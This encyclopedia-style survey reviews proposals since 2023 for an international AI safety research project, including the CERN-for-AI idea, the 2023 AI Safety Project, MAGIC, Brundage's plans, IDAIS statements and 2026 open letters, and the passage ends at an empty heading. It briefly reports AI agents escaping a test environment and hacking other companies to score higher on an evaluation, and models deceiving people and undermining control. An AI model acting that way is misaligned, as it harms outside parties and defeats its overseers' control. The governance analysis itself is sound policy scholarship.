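# Proposals for an international AI safety research project since 2023

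## What counts as an international AI safety research project

An international AI safety research project is an institution in which several states pool money, staff or computing power to do technical research on AI safety. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and think tanks have published several designs for one. The best known are the "AI Safety Project" described by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, and the "CERN for AI safety", a shared laboratory named after the European particle physics organisation near Geneva. After the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, still found no single global institution that promoted or researched safer AI, but it did find national institutes that had begun to sign cooperation agreements with each other.

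Part of the argument for sharing the work is economic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes better understanding of how AI systems behave, and better control over them, as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. For example, a reliable way to check a model for dangerous behaviour helps every country where people use that model. Each government therefore has a reason to let another one pay, and together they may spend too little.

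A few terms recur in all the designs. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever holds them can run, alter and copy the model. Frontier developers mostly keep their weights to themselves and sell API access, which lets customers use the model through the company's servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. This difference matters because some safety research needs only a model's answers and some needs the weights.

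### The research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly. People like to hear that they are right, so the chatbot learns to agree with users who are wrong. An alignment researcher would change the ratings or the training method until the chatbot corrects such users, then check whether it still does so in conversations unlike those used in training.

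Interpretability researchers try to understand a model by studying its internal computations. For example, they might run a model on thousands of true and false statements, record the internal activity each one produces, and look for a pattern that separates the true from the false. A reliable pattern could serve as a kind of lie detector. Researchers need the model's weights for this work, or at least access to its internal activity, which an ordinary API does not provide.

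An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially where the ability is dangerous. A tester might place a model in an isolated copy of a company's computer network, tell it to obtain a file it has no permission to open, and record how often it succeeds and how much help it needs. API access is enough for many tests, but testers often want a version of the model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

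Studies of AI's effects on jobs, elections or copyright may be just as important, but they need different staff and far less computing power. The designs discussed here mostly do not include them.

### Panels, inspectorates, joint development and networks

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals for new international bodies into seven models. It lists joint research separately from building scientific consensus and enforcing standards, though in practice people often conflate the three.

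An expert panel summarises research that others have done. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments aim to inform policy without prescribing it. A panel can report that nobody has a dependable test for deception in AI models, but it has no laboratory to develop one. It also depends on what outsiders can find out. Maas and Villalobos cite an objection by Bak-Coleman and others that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data, whereas climate scientists have plenty. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, nonetheless doubts that a CERN for AI would work in practice and thinks a panel is more feasible.

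An inspectorate, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would enforce rules. Maas and Villalobos list one such proposal, from Altman and others, for an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Inspectors would also run evaluations, so their daily work might look much like that of a research institute. But an inspectorate could demand a model and act on the result, whereas a research institute tests the models it can obtain and publishes what it finds.

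How much an international research project would help depends on what is holding AI safety back. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix. It proposes that states first agree on red lines and then set up a verification body, with the technical work done inside that process. On this view, an international research project is at best secondary. The post concedes that readers who reject its premise may reach other conclusions. A fair reason to hesitate over the premise is that inspectors need tests that work, and somebody has to invent them. Whether that can wait until after a treaty is a matter of judgement, and the post's examples from nuclear and ozone diplomacy do not settle it for AI.

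Joint development means that several states build frontier models together. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes both an inspectorate and a joint developer, neither of which would mainly do safety research. The inspectorate would be a monitoring agency, backed by restrictions on chip imports, so that only countries with verifiable commitments to safe practice could accumulate large amounts of computing power. The joint developer, a "CERN for AI", would centralise the training of frontier models in one facility and distribute them under the agency's supervision.

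Finally, networks of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, do not count as projects under this definition. Their members can compare methods and run exercises together, but each keeps its own budget, staff and priorities. A network would count if its members paid into a common fund and hired researchers jointly.

### Two plans that promise safety and fall outside

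The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is the hardest case for this definition. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single secure facility a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), in one common version, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Signatory states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere else. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 arithmetical operations for 2023, to be lowered as training methods become more efficient. Cloud providers would block larger runs, and member states would track AI chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

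Safety is central to the MAGIC plan. Staff would begin with systems about as capable as the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, and look for provably safe designs with the same abilities. They would then move slowly to more capable systems, waiting whenever they lacked a proof of safety. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for such designs, and that concentrating the work in one place could slow it down, since a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. It does not address whether a global ban is politically feasible.

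MAGIC still falls outside the definition. Its purpose is to build advanced AI and distribute the benefits among its members, with safety as a condition for proceeding. It also requires an enforced ban on everyone else, which makes it both a joint development project and an inspectorate. A footnote in the paper also supports excluding it. The footnote describes a version in which AI safety research "external to MAGIC" would take on the fundamental technical problems: interpretability, formal proofs that a system stays within bounds, and ultimately alignment. An international project devoted to that external research would fit the definition well.

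In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes that a small but growing coalition of companies and countries merge their frontier AI efforts into one civilian project. The partners would first design highly secure chips and data centres. They would then speed up safety research, agree on a plan for scaling AI well beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned with human values, carry out that plan, and distribute reduced versions of the resulting systems around the world. Brundage expects these steps to overlap, but wants early investment in security and safety because thieves could steal capabilities developed without strong security.

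Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, and it may not be the one with the most advanced model. A single project far ahead of the rest could also slow down when a safety problem appeared, which companies in a close race can hardly do. The second reason holds only if the project leads in capabilities, so Brundage's plan counts as joint development, however much safety work it contains. His second step would be an international AI safety research project if it were taken alone and financed by states, but in his plan it prepares for building superhuman systems. Brundage says the idea has a low "policy readiness level" and is not sure it is the right plan overall.

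Safety research and the building of stronger systems advance each other, so someone could object that the line between them is artificial. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same performance out of a smaller and less opaque model. The method would be a safety advance, but if it leaked, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. A safety laboratory may also have to train its own models in order to study them. The line therefore has to separate training a model to learn about it from training a model to use it or to stay ahead of others. Some cases will fall in between, but MAGIC and Brundage's plan do not.

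The two kinds of institution would also need very different levels of cooperation from states and companies. A safety laboratory can open with a few willing states while the companies continue as before. MAGIC needs near-universal membership and the power to shut down competitors, and Brundage's project needs rival companies to give up their independence.

### How CERN and ITER work

Most designs borrow from CERN, and some from ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces CERN to a 1949 proposal. Twelve European states founded the organisation in September 1954, when its convention came into force after about five years of diplomacy. Slovenia became the twenty-fifth member state in June 2025, so the figure of 23 that often appears in writing on AI governance is out of date.

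The convention gives each member state one vote in CERN's governing Council and ties its contribution to its national income. Members contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year in total. Germany pays about a fifth of that and has one vote, the same as Estonia. The convention also bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. The publication rule would be awkward for AI; Hausenloy and colleagues, for instance, want MAGIC's research vetted before even scientists from signatory countries may see it.

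*The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science Business, lists six attributes that Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credits for CERN's success. A treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and financial stability. CERN takes only public money, to keep private interests out of its decisions. Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body, so that neither researchers nor ministries decide alone. The list also includes long-term funding. Cairne has an interest in the comparison because it campaigns for a similar laboratory for AI, but these features of CERN are documented.

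ITER took longer to set up and runs on different terms. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea of a joint fusion project at their Geneva summit in 1985, and the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea signed the ITER agreement in 2006. The European Union bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the other six parties about 9 per cent each. They contribute most of this as components made by their own industries and the rest in cash. The ITER Council's most important decisions require unanimity, but it decides some other matters by votes weighted by contribution when it cannot reach consensus. In 2024 the ITER organisation scheduled research operations to start in 2034.

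States pooled their money for CERN, ITER and the International Space Station because no university, and not every country, could afford the fixed costs. Sastry and colleagues see a similar reason to pool money in AI, where large computing clusters are now expensive in the same way. They add that all three projects brought geopolitical rivals together. This is true of CERN only in a limited sense, since the Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with it from 1967 and Russia was an observer from 1991 to 2022 but never a full member. ITER is the better precedent for a project that includes both the United States and China, though it has had long delays.

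Others doubt that the comparison with CERN applies at all. Frazier, who studied CERN's history closely, stresses the unusual conditions of its founding and the peculiarities of particle physics. EU Science Diplomacy, in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, reports that critics called the CERN label "misleading" for an AI research infrastructure because today's politics do not resemble those of the early 1950s. They also argued that the computing power for AI research need not be in one place. Another difference is that CERN's physicists study what their own machine produces, while an AI safety laboratory would largely study models that belong to companies.

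### The label "CERN for AI"

The label "CERN for AI" is older than the safety proposals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested a CERN for AI at the 2017 AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). CLAIRE (now Cairne), which aimed for European excellence in AI, says in *CERN for AI* that it began using the phrase in 2018. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) developed in more detail.

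By late 2023, Maas and Villalobos had counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions. That figure covers all seven of their institutional models, including panels and inspectorates, though people sometimes mistake it for a count of proposals for a "CERN for AI". The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that label. This count comes second-hand from a reply that the LessWrong post's author drafted with the AI model Claude. According to the reply, the label covers a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a scheme to secure computing power for European industry, and a joint project to build frontier models.

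European projects and proposals have stretched the CERN analogy further. GCSP names InvestAI, the European Union's programme of public investment in AI, and ICAIN, a network launched by Switzerland to share computing power, as projects that have relied on it. *CERN for AI*, by Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, uses the phrase for an EU-wide effort to build "world-class, trustworthy AI models". When Swissinfo asked what the European Commission's own initiative would mean for Switzerland, where CERN is based, a spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic and the initiative was normally aimed at EU countries. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who have long campaigned for a European laboratory, warned against diluting or repackaging the concept in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

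The clearest way through is the one Sastry and colleagues took, which was to ask what the shared machines would be for. They distinguish four versions:

| Version | What the project would do | Under the definition used here |
|---|---|---|
| General CERN for AI | Provide computing power for any large AI research project | Outside, unless it reserves a share for safety research |
| CERN for Frontier AI | Train frontier models safely and for broadly shared benefit | Outside: joint development |
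| CERN for AI for Good | Apply AI to clean energy, medicine and development goals | Outside: applied research |
| CERN for AI Safety | Improve understanding and control of AI systems' behaviour | Inside |

Actual proposals do not always fit in one row. In *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* (2023), Wright complained that it was often unclear whether such proposals were meant to promote safety or capabilities, and that the familiar CERN name could give people a false sense that they knew how to build the institution.

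## The AI Safety Project in the 2023 paper on international institutions

The name "AI Safety Project" comes from a white paper that Ho and colleagues published in July 2023. Three of its eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto did contract work there. The other six, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had academic affiliations. Five of the eleven thus had ties to companies whose models the Project would need. They were well placed to know what those companies might agree to, but their employers had a reason to prefer voluntary terms to compulsory ones.

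"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists eight tasks that might need to be done internationally and groups them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, like the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IAEA. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it, as the Gavi partnership does with vaccines. The AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN and ITER, would do technical research on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse.

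### Mandate, resources and founders

The paper describes the Project in fewer than a thousand words, including footnotes. Its mandate is to study how reliably models behave and what dangerous capabilities they have, develop training methods that reduce or control those problems, and work out procedures for deployment, such as security, monitoring and accident response. If its staff found that a model could help someone make a toxic chemical, they might measure how much it helped, look for a way to train the ability out without ruining the model's general knowledge of chemistry, and design the monitoring that a company would need if the training failed.

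The Project would have a large amount of computing power, a staff of engineers, and leading experts in AI, AI safety and other relevant fields. It would get its models through agreements with the leading developers and would have no legal power to demand them. The paper cites two earlier suggestions of this kind, one in a podcast interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella and the other in a *Politico* article by Samuel Hammond that called for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety".

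People in different countries see the risks of AI differently, so the authors expected those already worried about these risks to start the Project. They named the US and UK governments, companies that aim to build AGI, and civil society groups. Membership would eventually need to become broad so that developers around the world would recognise and use the research.

CERN and ITER are organisations of governments, but the authors say the Project need not be one, because it should benefit from the expertise in companies and civil society. Taken literally, this would allow companies and charities to run it without any state, in which case it would not count as an international AI safety research project in the sense used here. It would count if the US and UK governments were among its founders.

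The Project would publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Member states could collectively own other innovations with commercial value, or license them cheaply, an arrangement modeled on CERN's. This is meant to attract members by offering them something outsiders do not get, since any government could read the safety findings without paying. The paper has no rule for sorting results into the two groups, and some would be hard to place, such as a training method that makes a model both more reliable and more useful.

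The proposal leaves out nearly everything a founding treaty would have to settle, including the budget, allocation of seats, voting rule and legal form. The closest it comes to a cost estimate is a footnote elsewhere in the paper, on the cost of staying at the cutting edge, which cites a news report about Anthropic's "$5B, 4-year plan" to compete with OpenAI. A laboratory that borrowed its models would presumably need less money than a company that trains them. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the staff would work in one place. One alternative to a single site was Charlotte Stix's idea for Europe, described in *International AI Institutions*, in which a headquarters oversees a network of affiliated laboratories that do most of the research.

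### How the Project is supposed to speed up research

The authors expect the Project to accelerate safety research. Its founders would pool their resources to pay for computing power and engineering on an ambitious scale. These facilities, the access to models and the Project's international standing would attract researchers, including some who would not otherwise work on AI safety. The researchers would form a community focused on safety, in which they could share information more easily, and good leaders would direct their work towards the most important questions. The resulting methods would reduce the risks of powerful models and allow people to use AI safely for more purposes. In a footnote, the authors also argue for shared funding on the grounds that safety research is a public good.

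The newcomers matter most in this chain. If the Project hired only people who already did safety research at companies or universities, they would have better equipment and closer colleagues, but the field would have no more researchers than before. The paper doesn't estimate how many newcomers would join, and it gives no evidence from CERN or ITER that a prestigious laboratory draws new people into a field rather than gathering those already in it. The last link is also uncertain, because a published method reduces risk only if developers adopt it, and the paper relies on broad membership to bring about adoption.

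### The marks in the paper's table

A table in the paper sets the eight functions against four objectives and marks each pair "Yes", "No" or "Maybe":

| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
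| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Safety research has the weakest of the eight rows, with a single "Maybe". Ho and colleagues think international research could help if it speeds up progress on safety or spreads the results more widely. Companies and universities already do such research, so the doubt is about whether an international body would add to what they would achieve without it, not about whether safety research makes AI safer. International standards get a "Yes" for the same objective, probably because no company or single country can set them for everyone.

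The Project gets a "No" under geopolitical risk because of how the authors define that objective. They worry that states will regulate AI too lightly for fear of falling behind their rivals. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips address that fear directly by helping each state see or limit what the others do, while a better training method would leave the rivalry unchanged. The "No" may still be a little harsh, because the authors suggest elsewhere that automated monitoring could let inspectors look closely at large training runs without exposing secrets, and somebody would have to develop the tools. But their mandate for the Project does not mention tools for checking treaties.

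The table's row for existing international efforts is empty under safety research. The text mentions two plans that might grow into multilateral safety research, the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce and the proposed US-led Multilateral AI Research Institute, and describes both as exploratory.

### Talent, access and an undecided verdict

The table lists diverting talent and model access as two challenges for the Project. The authors think safety researchers may do their best work close to the people who build the models, and that companies need such experts on staff. If the Project hired them away, the people left working on the most advanced models could be less careful. The authors suggest dual appointments or advisory roles, so that a researcher could work for the Project without leaving a company. They add that the problem may shrink if the practice of AI safety becomes an institution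 separate from research and development.

Access is difficult because anyone who can study a model closely may also be able to steal it. Someone at the Project could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design and training to rebuild it. The company would lose a valuable asset, and a dangerous technology might spread. The authors propose to restrict membership, keep information in separate compartments, control how researchers use each model, and review work internally. They also note that an API is enough for developing evaluations and methods of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and that interpretability research may not need the weights of the latest models.

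*Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, set a stricter condition, access to the most capable models "from all relevant developers". One refusal could therefore matter a good deal, because the Project might miss a danger that appears only in that company's models. Ho also asked which parts of safety research suit a collaboration and which the companies should do themselves, a division that the paper does not attempt.

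The remedies for the access problem conflict with other parts of the design. The paper calls for both broad membership, so that the whole world uses the research, and restricted membership, so that nobody steals the models. A Project could start small and expand later, but each new member would presumably ask for the same access as the founders. The paper also calls for information to move more freely among researchers while the Project compartmentalizes some of it. This conflict would arise immediately, because researchers who may not tell colleagues how a company trained its model lose part of the benefit of working together.

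Ho and colleagues do not recommend building the Project. They expect technical progress on safety to be a priority, but conclude that "it remains to be seen" whether the Project would be the most effective way to achieve it, given the problems of access and staffing. They view the Commission more favorably, calling its objective worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubt that it could build consensus effectively. They do not claim that their four models are the most promising way to group the functions. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute six weeks later, Ho repeated both doubts about the Project and listed what needed more study: which models best fit present needs, how to design them in practice, and whether the problems of viability can be resolved.

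### Merging the Project with another institution

The authors call the Project and the Commission "an obvious pairing". A Commission could expand from summarising research to doing some, or a Project could summarise the field as part of its work and gradually become the body whose judgement others accept. Pairing them might help because a Project would produce some of the research a Commission would otherwise lack. The authors warn that a Commission would find little existing research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers.

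The pairing has a drawback that "International Institutions for Advanced AI" does not discuss. The paper calls for a clear buffer between a Commission's experts and the governments that act on its findings. A merged body would need a similar buffer against companies, because it would depend on their goodwill for access to models while reporting to the world on how dangerous those models are.

The other possible partner is the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would probably do safety research anyway, and with more resources it could become a world-leading Safety Project. Merging the two would ease the access problem, since the Collaborative would have advanced models of its own or under contract. But the merged project would also take on the Collaborative's main difficulty of sharing powerful general-purpose systems widely without spreading dangerous ones. If the Collaborative trained its own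 frontier models, the merger would produce a joint development project with a safety department. Ian Hogarth proposed an AI project modelled on CERN before he chaired the UK taskforce, and the authors cite his article in discussing the Collaborative.

### How later writers used the model

Maas and Villalobos reviewed the proposals for joint research in September 2023 and found "few sustained critiques" of them. Their review, *International AI Institutions*, lists two specific problems with a safety laboratory, lost in-house expertise and leaking models, and both come from the paper that proposed the laboratory. The review also reports a more basic objection from Kaushik and Korda, who had argued that a government cannot greatly accelerate safety research through one large project. They considered the Manhattan Project the wrong comparison because it had a single goal, while AI researchers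 have "ten thousand different ideas" about what safety means and how to achieve it.

This objection applies more to Hammond's Manhattan Project than to a laboratory modelled on CERN, where many groups can pursue different questions with shared equipment. Still, someone at the AI Safety Project would have to decide which ideas get the computing power. The paper says only that the project should have exceptional leaders and governance structures that direct work to the critical questions, which assumes that the leaders could identify those questions.

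The idea of an international research project also appeared in the debate over open-weight models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of release. One benefit is that outside researchers can study the models and make them safer. The paper's suggestions for advancing safety research without open release include large cash rewards for breakthroughs, agreements by companies to spend a fixed share of profits or research hours on safety, and, in the long term, an international collaboration like CERN or ITER. The collaboration would let leading nations share findings openly and securely and would spread the cost.

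Seger and colleagues describe dangers and safeguards similar to those in the July paper, with two differences. First, they worry that companies would have less incentive to do their own safety research if an international body did it. Dual appointments would not fully solve this, because a company could keep its experts and still cut their budget. Second, the July paper says that dual appointments, restricted membership and information security could help, while Seger and colleagues call it imperative to combine any such project with measures of this kind. Neither paper proposes a constitution or a budget for the project.

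In later writing on a "CERN for AI", Chatham House also said that a new organisation studying the safety of frontier models would need "privileged, structured access" to them from industry, as well as staff to manage relations with companies and states, and lasting funding. It added that researchers from countries with little computing power could take part, a benefit missing from the July paper's case for the Project.

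Other authors mostly cite the paper as one proposal among many. Hausenloy and colleagues list it in the references of their plan for MAGIC. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) still groups it with work that draws on existing institutions, and reports that many scholars think it inappropriate to copy any single institution. The paper thus remained a standard reference, but there is little sign that anyone developed the Project into a detailed plan.

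### What Brundage proposed afterwards

Ho and colleagues do not seem to have revised the Project. In the summer of 2026, the website of Oxford's AI governance institute still carried their original abstract, including the remark about open questions of viability. Brundage, however, has since put forward different ideas of his own.

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage published a plan to merge frontier AI efforts into one civilian project. This would remove both of the AI Safety Project's obstacles. Because the companies would be part of the merged project, safety researchers would not have to leave a developer to join, and the models would already be there. Brundage describes the research in more detail than the 2023 paper does. Companies would red-team each other's models, and AI systems would do part of the safety research under human supervision. Outside scientists could do interpretability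 research on the most capable models through specially designed APIs or on site. The companies would combine their separate policies on when it is safe to build a stronger model, and the public would have a say in how much risk to accept.

Brundage also suggests a way to start, which the 2023 design lacks. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent, so that nobody takes a large risk in one step. Participants could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have joined. A safety laboratory could use both ideas without a merger. Brundage does not present the plan as a correction of the earlier paper. He also gave input or feedback on *Building CERN for AI*, a European design by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG).

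By 2026 Brundage was working on outside audits. In January, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), based on the principle that AI companies should not assess their own work. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a US non-profit think tank whose goal is to make third-party audits of frontier AI effective and universal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards.

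In the 2023 scheme, such audits count as compliance monitoring, which is the Governance Organization's job. But auditors would face the same access problem as the Project, because Brundage and colleagues want them to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". If companies agree to that, a future research laboratory could learn from the terms which safeguards they will accept. The laboratory would probably have to ask for more, since its researchers need to publish enough for others to use their methods, while an auditor can report its findings on a company without revealing how the company's models work.

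## Scientists' calls for a CERN for AI safety, and the treaties proposed to create one

Ho and colleagues described the AI Safety Project but did not recommend it. Other researchers and campaigners have asked governments for a shared laboratory, and some have drafted treaties to create one. These treaties would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The research would then help determine when the cap can safely rise, a purpose it lacks in the 2023 paper.

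### A petition and an open letter

In the spring of 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, made an early appeal for a publicly funded computing centre with about 100,000 AI chips, where researchers could train large open-source models. Specialists would do riskier work in laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, and publish what they learned about safety. LAION's petition, addressed to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, gathered 3,627 signatures, but openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as failed and notes that the petitioner never submitted it.

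Visitors to the petition's page argued mainly about openness. Supporters thought open models would keep a few powerful owners from controlling the technology, while opponents feared that anyone could use them to develop something lethal. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich agreed that researchers needed such a facility, but thought the petition oversold large language models, which he believed produced too many falsehoods for most uses. He wanted the money to support more varied approaches. The laboratory LAION proposed would have been a general computing centre with a safety wing, and only that wing would count as an international AI safety research project.

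The phrase "CERN for AI safety" became better known through an open letter of October 2023. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster then studying for a master's degree in mathematics at the University of Bergen, led the initiative. He and his colleagues released the letter just before the UK's AI Safety Summit and wanted the summit to set up a working group that would draft a treaty. They proposed four components:

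- worldwide limits on the computing power used to train any model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve
- a CERN for AI Safety
- access through APIs to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits, so that countries have less reason to race
- a commission to monitor compliance

The letter describes the second component in one sentence, as "a collaborative AI safety laboratory akin to CERN" that would pool resources, expertise and knowledge. The laboratory would serve as "a cooperative platform for safe AI development and safety research". The word "development" would allow the laboratory to build advanced systems as well as study them. Bilge's group dropped that word in its press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), and described only a "grand-scale collaborative effort" for safety. The press release also left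 out the component on APIs. Neither document specifies who would pay for the laboratory, which countries would join, whose models it would study, or whether the laboratory itself would have to obey the limits on computing power.

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who had recently briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board, also signed. Of the seven people, including Bilge, who published statements alongside the letter, only Marcus mentioned the laboratory. Bengio asked governments to agree that safety research was urgent, but did not say where it should take place. Geoffrey Odlum, a former US diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation, defended the treaty by citing the agreements on nuclear, chemical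 and biological weapons. The signatures show support for a treaty, but it is harder to tell how many signatories cared about the laboratory.

### What Chinese and Western scientists asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. The participants called for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the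 same proportion. They did not ask anyone to pool this money.

The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, mostly concerned red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone design weapons of mass destruction. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeated the demand for a third of research budgets and proposed a stronger technical network, with visiting researchers, conferences and workshops. Researchers could take part while still employed by their own institutions.

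In September 2024, scientists meeting in Venice issued the first of these statements to call for pooled money. They asked states, philanthropists, companies and experts to support independent research through a series of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system without having to trust whoever makes it. For example, if a developer claimed that its model failed every test for helping with biological weapons, a verification method would let a foreign government confirm the result without seeing the company's secrets. The scientists hoped that states could later also use such methods to check each other's large training runs.

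Copies of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) differ on how large the funds should become. The copy archived by the database AGORA says they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The copy reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the magazine Noema, gives a target of one third. Either amount would be far more than CERN's members contribute. The role of companies is also unclear. The statement lists corporations among those who should enable the research, but says that a wide range of governments and philanthropists should fund it so that it stays independent.

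The Venice funds would count as an international AI safety research project if several states paid into them. They would support work in many places, so governments could begin without agreeing on a site or hiring a large staff. The researchers would still need models to study. The scientists wanted independent auditors to have access to developers' staff, systems and records, but did not ask for the same access for researchers paid by the funds.

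The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025, with Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* summarises its statement as a call for safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines, and AI systems that are safe by design. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* also highlights the red lines and the research on safe design. The scientists still wanted more research, but the organisers' summary does not mention the funds proposed in Venice. It gives more space to evidence that existing models can deceive people and undermine attempts to control them, which may explain the attention to rules for developers. The organisers planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026.

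### The letters of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI developers published the next large appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

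The employees wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. They wanted the US government to back "an international effort" to create the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as a way to slow development if that ever became necessary. The employees were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

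Part of this request is for safety research. A government that wanted to pace AI development might need to measure how much of a company's research AI systems already do, or to confirm that a foreign data centre is not running a larger training run than agreed. Reliable methods for both still have to be invented, and the Venice funds were meant to pay for work on the second. Such research would fit the definition used here if several governments financed it together. But an "international effort" could also mean separate national programmes or diplomacy, and the request covers tools for controlling the speed of development, not methods for making AI systems reliable. The request therefore overlaps with the proposal for a CERN for AI safety but does not itself propose one.

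The endorsement by OpenAI and Anthropic matters for a future research project because researchers would need access to models from companies like these, which have now publicly supported an international effort. No such company had publicly supported the October 2023 letter, although some of their staff signed it. However, endorsing a letter does not commit a company to giving outsiders access.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI development. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), it would set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The body would not primarily do research, although a public record of how models escaped their test environments would give safety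 researchers useful data. The signatories considered voluntary commitments by companies insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures.

### Research bodies in the draft treaties

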